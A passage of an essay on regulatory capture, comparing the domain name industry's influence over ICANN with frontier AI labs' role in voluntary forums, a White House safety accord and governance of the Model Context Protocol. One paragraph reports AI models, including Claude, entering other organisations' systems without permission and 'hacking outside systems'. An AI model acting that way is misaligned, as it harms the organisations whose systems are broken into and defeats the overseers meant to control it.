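Jongen and Scholte expected people with less influence to have less confidence in ICANN, but mostly did not find this. Average confidence was 2.83 among insiders from East, Southeast and South Asia and 2.72 among those from sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 2.51 among North Americans and 2.42 among Europeans. Black participants averaged 2.76 and white participants 2.44. Women (2.48) and men (2.57) hardly differed. Government representatives, who can only advise the board, averaged 2.58, slightly higher than the domain name industry.

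Jongen and Scholte suggest that ICANN's efforts since 2012 to recruit and support people from underrepresented regions may explain part of this. The pattern was different among leaders outside ICANN, whom it had not recruited or supported. On the three-point scale, those in the Philippines averaged 1.27 and those in South Africa 1.29, compared with 1.93 in the United States. Because the survey was taken only once, it cannot show whether taking part increases trust in ICANN or people who already trust it are more likely to take part.

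Inequality inside ICANN thus does not seem to reduce participants' support for it much. This finding is about sociological legitimacy and does not show whether ICANN's outcomes reflect capture. A registrar may give ICANN a high score because its policies suit the registrar, and a campaigner may give the same score because meetings are open and polite, even after losing most of the arguments. The survey also left out most of the people whom capture would harm. Jongen and Scholte did not survey the general public because so few people have heard of ICANN, and someone who pays too much for a domain name may never learn who set the terms. Low scores would not have proved capture either, since people also lose confidence in bodies that are slow or confusing.

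### Other explanations and other suspects

Firms that must follow a rule have a good claim to help write it, since they know what it would cost and whether their systems could comply. ICANN's bylaws commit it to a process in which the "entities most affected" can assist in making policy, though they also list avoiding capture as a core value. Firms' knowledge is a good reason to hear registrars and perhaps to let them veto unworkable duties. It is a weaker reason for settling .org's prices in private, because the nonprofits that use .org were affected too.

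Critics also suspect trademark owners of having too much influence over ICANN, and the .org contract gives this view some support. Besides removing the price cap, the contract introduced Uniform Rapid Suspension, a procedure for quickly disabling names that infringe a trademark. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked ICANN to reconsider the contract mainly for that reason, and the non-commercial group also objected. Trademark owners gained from the same private contract negotiations as the registries. Together with the council seats that the board filled in 2009, this suggests that ICANN sometimes favours well-organised businesses, whether or not they sell domain names.

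Intergovernmental organisations also want special treatment for their names, which was the subject of the close vote in November 2025. Osvaldo Novoa, who represents internet providers, said his group would vote for the motion but thought it was the wrong way to protect those names. The vote is weak evidence that these organisations have captured ICANN, because they have no seats on the council and the motion needed broad support from both houses.

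Many of the people making these accusations have interests of their own. Domain investors and Namecheap wanted cheaper names, Public Interest Registry had income at stake, and ICANN paid the economists who supported its position. The non-commercial group and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had less money at stake. Both objected to the trademark procedure, and the non-commercial group also objected to the prices.

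In early 2026 ICANN was still debating its accountability, and it asked for comments on a bylaw change meant to address concerns that it was not carrying out reviews its bylaws require (ICANN, 2026). In July its constituent groups approved separate changes concerning oversight of the root zone's technical management, which did not alter the council's two houses (Empowered Community Administration, *Empowered Community Approval Notice*, 2026).

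CADE's *ICANN briefing* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the council set up a working group on abuse policy, to consider whether registrars that find a malicious domain name should have to look for others connected to it. Registrars would bear most of the cost, and potential fraud victims would get most of the benefit. If the resulting policy needs a supermajority, the council's three registrars could block it by voting together and winning one more vote from their own house or four from the other.

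## Whether AI forums strengthen the frontier labs

Much of the domain name industry's influence over ICANN comes from voting on policies and negotiating contracts that bind its own members. No equivalent body makes rules for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The labs do take part in looser arrangements, and four of these differ in who participates and who decides:

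| Arrangement | Who takes part | Who decides | Force of the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, since 2023 | AI companies | The companies | Recommendations |
| AI summits, since 2023 | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society | Governments | Voluntary declarations |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The US government and six companies | The companies, on dates agreed with the government | Voluntary commitments |
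| Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools, since 2024 | Anyone can contribute | Maintainers who all work for a few companies | A standard that developers are free to ignore |

None of the four clearly shares authority among different kinds of actors, as multistakeholder governance requires. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded to develop safety practices, is an industry association. Companies and campaigners speak at the summits, but governments adopt the declarations. Anyone can contribute to MCP, but company employees decide what goes into it.

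The White House accord comes closest, because both a government and companies signed it. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed on four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. In December the companies and a White House task force agreed on dates. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December, but the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

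The government therefore helped to set the timetable, but the companies hire the auditors and their own boards receive the reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as industry self-regulation, which seems right.

### What the labs know and can afford

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

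The events before the accord show this gap in knowledge. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An official who relied on what executives chose to share might have learned of the danger too late.

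Governments can narrow this gap by testing models themselves. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). This gives officials their own evidence, though they get it by agreement with the companies they are assessing.

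Money and staff matter most where the work is long or the schedule unpredictable. The AI summits have no permanent secretariat, and each host government makes its own arrangements. A lab with a full-time policy team can adapt to a new host and agenda more easily than a charity that has to raise money for travel. Authorship of internet standards gives a rough measure of how unequal an open process can be. In the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of draft standards from 2010 to 2019. This concentration could reflect skill as well as an employer's money.

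### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held four AI summits, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan et al., March 2026) assessed how much say researchers and civil society had in them.

Civil society's access to the AI summits improved over time. Few civil society groups attended Bletchley. Paris had a steering committee and working groups that included them, but organisers restricted entry to the main summit. In New Delhi the Indian government put civil society sessions on the official programme and admitted the general public. Even so, Hickok and colleagues found little connection between those sessions and the summit's decisions. Civil society could not attend on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives.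 More than 90 countries signed the final declaration, which recognised multistakeholder cooperation but included no way to track whether anyone kept their voluntary commitments.

Hickok and colleagues call this a "participation paradox" because civil society groups are invited to speak more often but still have little part in setting the agenda or making decisions. This closely resembles Mueller's complaint that ICANN offered people a voice instead of power. But the evidence is weaker than the evidence about ICANN. Hickok and colleagues work for organisations that promote wider participation, and they helped run a side event in New Delhi for more than 400 people. Palfrey and colleagues traced comments to ICANN into the final text, while Hickok and colleagues describe procedures and access without doing the same for particular proposals.

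Civil society's exclusion also does not show that the labs prevailed. Hickok and colleagues point to a photograph of the prime minister holding hands with technology executives, most of them American. The photograph shows that the executives had access to him, but governments wrote the declaration, and they asked little of anyone in it.

The UN General Assembly created another forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in August 2025 and planned its first session for Geneva in July 2026. It brings governments and other groups together for discussion but, like the Internet Governance Forum, cannot bind them. Hickok and colleagues wanted civil society to shape the agenda before the Dialogue met. That would let campaigners influence which problems governments discuss, though governments could still ignore what they heard.

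### Who controls the Model Context Protocol

A company can also gain influence by writing a standard before anyone else does. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. Developers had often needed a separate connection between each AI system and each tool, and MCP gave them one format for all these connections. It now supports more than 170,000 tools. Each addition makes the standard more useful to everyone else, so the people who control it have power even though no law requires its use.

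In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI, Google and others under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. *From TCP/IP to MCP*, by Ben Bucknall, Andrew Byrley and Lewis Hammond, found that authority remained concentrated under the new arrangements. Eight "platinum" members pay the highest fees: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. The next tier of members shares one board seat, and the lower tiers have none.

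The foundation's charter allows no more than eight platinum members. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto an increase in that number or any other change to the charter, because they contributed the original projects. MCP also has its own leadership, two lead maintainers who hold their posts for life and have ultimate authority over the protocol. Only they can propose changes to how the project is governed, and contributors cannot remove them.

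Whether the labs have a majority on the foundation's board depends on which companies count as labs. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appoint three of its nine members. Adding Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, brings the total to five.

A security dispute over MCP shows why control of the protocol matters. In April 2026 the firm OX Security reported that software built with MCP's official development kits could pass unchecked commands to a computer's operating system. One proposed remedy was to run only verified programs. Anthropic replied that MCP assumes its settings are trustworthy, which leaves application developers responsible for protecting them. The remedy would have stopped every existing program of that type from launching, so Anthropic may have made a sensible engineering choice. But other developers had to deal with the consequences without having a vote on the decision.

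Bucknall and colleagues do not accuse anyone of abusing this power. A small leadership can keep a fast-growing project coherent and may be able to impose security improvements more quickly. Dissatisfied developers can copy the code and start a rival, but they would struggle to attract users because most of the likely corporate backers already support MCP. The case is good evidence that companies can secure lasting control over a standard by moving early. It is weaker evidence about safety rules, which would require people to do things they might otherwise avoid.

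The Frontier Model Forum could give companies a similar head start in safety testing. Its recommendations have no legal force, but a government without its own testing methods may adopt the ones the industry has already written. The six signatories of the White House accord also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

### Promises in place of law

Voluntary commitments can help a company if they make legislation seem unnecessary. In mid-September 2026, US senators were negotiating a bill that would have created a duty of care for AI companies, allowed Washington to block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). About two weeks later, Trump signed the accord and said AI firms should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. By 1 October,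 a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the bipartisan talks had stalled by the morning of the signing, so the signing did not cause the breakdown. It may have made the talks harder to revive, and the best evidence of that would be senators or officials citing the accord as their reason for opposing a bill. The accord also does not rule out later laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

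A law based on the accord might also help its signatories by doing what economists call raising rivals' costs. An internal checking team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee would burden a small company more than Google, and the six signatories would already have them. This is still only a possibility, because the accord imposes no legal duties. Higher costs for small developers could be justified if their models were as dangerous as those of the large labs.

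### What 100 news articles can show

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to document the industry's methods. It lists 27 mechanisms in five categories, including lobbying, the movement of staff between government and industry, and standard-setting by groups of companies that exclude others. Birhane and colleagues then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Researchers already studying the subject had collected 25 of these, and the other 75 were Reuters articles from three periods around the first three AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

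Two people read each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. They recorded 249 instances. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and ways of getting around the law, such as breaching privacy or copyright rules or interpreting them in disputed ways. In 49 articles, someone also offered a justification, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

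The numbers depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the expert-collected articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Labelling the articles also required much judgement. Before discussing their answers, the two readers agreed completely on 21 articles and had no mechanism in common on 35.

A sample of news cannot show how often capture happens, and Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure its extent or its effect on regulation. Their method counts attempts at influence whether or not they succeeded. It also depends on news coverage, which is likely to include a public speech against red tape but probably not a change to the ninth draft of a technical standard. At ICANN, the domain name industry's ability to stay involved for long periods seems to matter most in that kind of drafting. The study is therefore most useful as a catalogue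 of methods of influence. To demonstrate capture, a critic would still need to connect those methods to a series of outcomes that harmed the public.

Birhane and colleagues mention a closer example from outside their sample. Companies helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which accompanies the AI Act. Like registrars at ICANN, they were helping to write a text linked to binding law. Critics cited in the paper say that successive drafts became weaker until protections for human rights were optional. The drafting record would be strong evidence of capture if it showed that the companies had asked for those changes and that the drafters had no better reason to make them.

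### Why there is no ICANN for AI

Mueller doubts that anyone could reproduce ICANN for AI. In his 2024 keynote, published by the Internet Governance Project, he asked about people who propose global AI governance, "What is their point of leverage for governance?" Domain name companies accept ICANN's contracts because they need a place in the shared root zone. A lab can train and sell a model without being on any shared list, so no single institution can make its rules a condition of entry.

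Mueller also pointed out that ICANN had unusually few rivals. Domain names were new, and no government except the United States had authority over them. Even so, ICANN took 18 years from its founding to become independent of the US government. AI is a harder case because many states already have authority over it or want it, and their security interests conflict.

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, stresses in *Silicon Sovereigns* that ICANN's task is narrow. This limits the comparison further. A standard procedure can settle a dispute between two parties who want the same domain name. Disputes about AI may concern a novelist's copyright, a hospital's diagnostic software or a model that helps people break into computers. The affected groups and the relevant expertise differ each time, so it would be hard to draw up a fixed list of stakeholder groups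 like the GNSO's.

MCP qualifies Mueller's argument slightly. Anthropic released it five months after he spoke, and it gives developers a practical reason to cooperate on one standard. But competing protocols can coexist much more easily than competing DNS roots, and controlling MCP doesn't give anyone the power to decide who may build a model or how safe it must be.

Most AI forums lack binding power, so a lab would gain little by capturing their decisions. It might benefit more from a forum that meets often, produces respectable promises and gives governments a reason to wait. Evidence of that harm would be a bill that had a realistic chance of passing until officials dropped or weakened it because a voluntary substitute existed. Nobody has yet shown this for the White House accord. Capture of decisions is still a concern for MCP, because developers depend on the standard whether or not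 it is binding.

### The case for including the companies

A government that excluded the labs would know less about the models it was trying to regulate and would still face lobbying. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI firms could capture a central government regulator. It adds that other groups with something to lose from AI, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, would also press the regulator to protect their interests.

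Much of the evidence Birhane and colleagues collected supports this defence. They found 10 prominent cases of people moving between government and industry in the United States, Britain and France. In four, an official still had a stake in a company while in office. These conflicts of interest arose inside governments, so leaving decisions to states alone would not remove them.

Wider participation can also expose companies to people with different interests. Hickok and colleagues credit wider participation with bringing equity and national sovereignty into the summit discussions. Companies can also check one another, as a registrar did when it challenged the .org contract. Among the AI labs, Amodei disagrees with much of the industry about the pace of development, and Basu calls him the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development. But labs that disagree about pace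 can still share an interest in avoiding liability or outside inspection, so their disagreements are a poor substitute for independent scrutiny.

### Safeguards

Hickok and colleagues criticise the summits for lacking a secretariat, a multi-year agenda and an open way of choosing hosts. They want governments, companies and civil society to deliberate together instead of on separate tracks. A standard process for handling contributions would let campaigners see what happened to their proposals, and regular monitoring would show which governments and companies had kept their promises. These changes would reduce the advantage of participants who have the resources to improvise, though they would not give anyone a vote.

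MCP could borrow from other technical bodies. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, also part of the Linux Foundation, has a separate board for organisations that use its software but do not sell it. Core maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used AI programming tool, can remove their lead maintainer by a supermajority vote. At the IETF, 10 randomly selected contributors appoint many of its leaders, and 20 eligible participants can petition for a similar committee to consider removing a leader. Bucknall and colleagues offer the IETF as a source of ideas rather than a model to copy exactly.

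Birhane and colleagues draw on the long campaigns against tobacco and drug companies to recommend binding rules for contact between officials and industry, declarations of conflicts of interest, and independent audits. The White House accord already calls for independent auditors, but they report to the company's board. The auditors would be more independent if a public body appointed them, and more useful to outsiders if they had to publish their findings.

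None of this would allow a member of the public to overturn a bad decision. For that, people affected by a standard or an audit would need the right to contest it before someone with the power to suspend it. Courts can do this when a company or government has broken a law, and Birhane and colleagues call for support for strategic litigation, among other efforts. Courts have much less to enforce when a promise is voluntary, so a right to challenge the accord would probably need legislation behind it. The reviewer's powers would matter as much as the right itself. Namecheap won its case over the .org contract, but the panel could only recommend a remedy.
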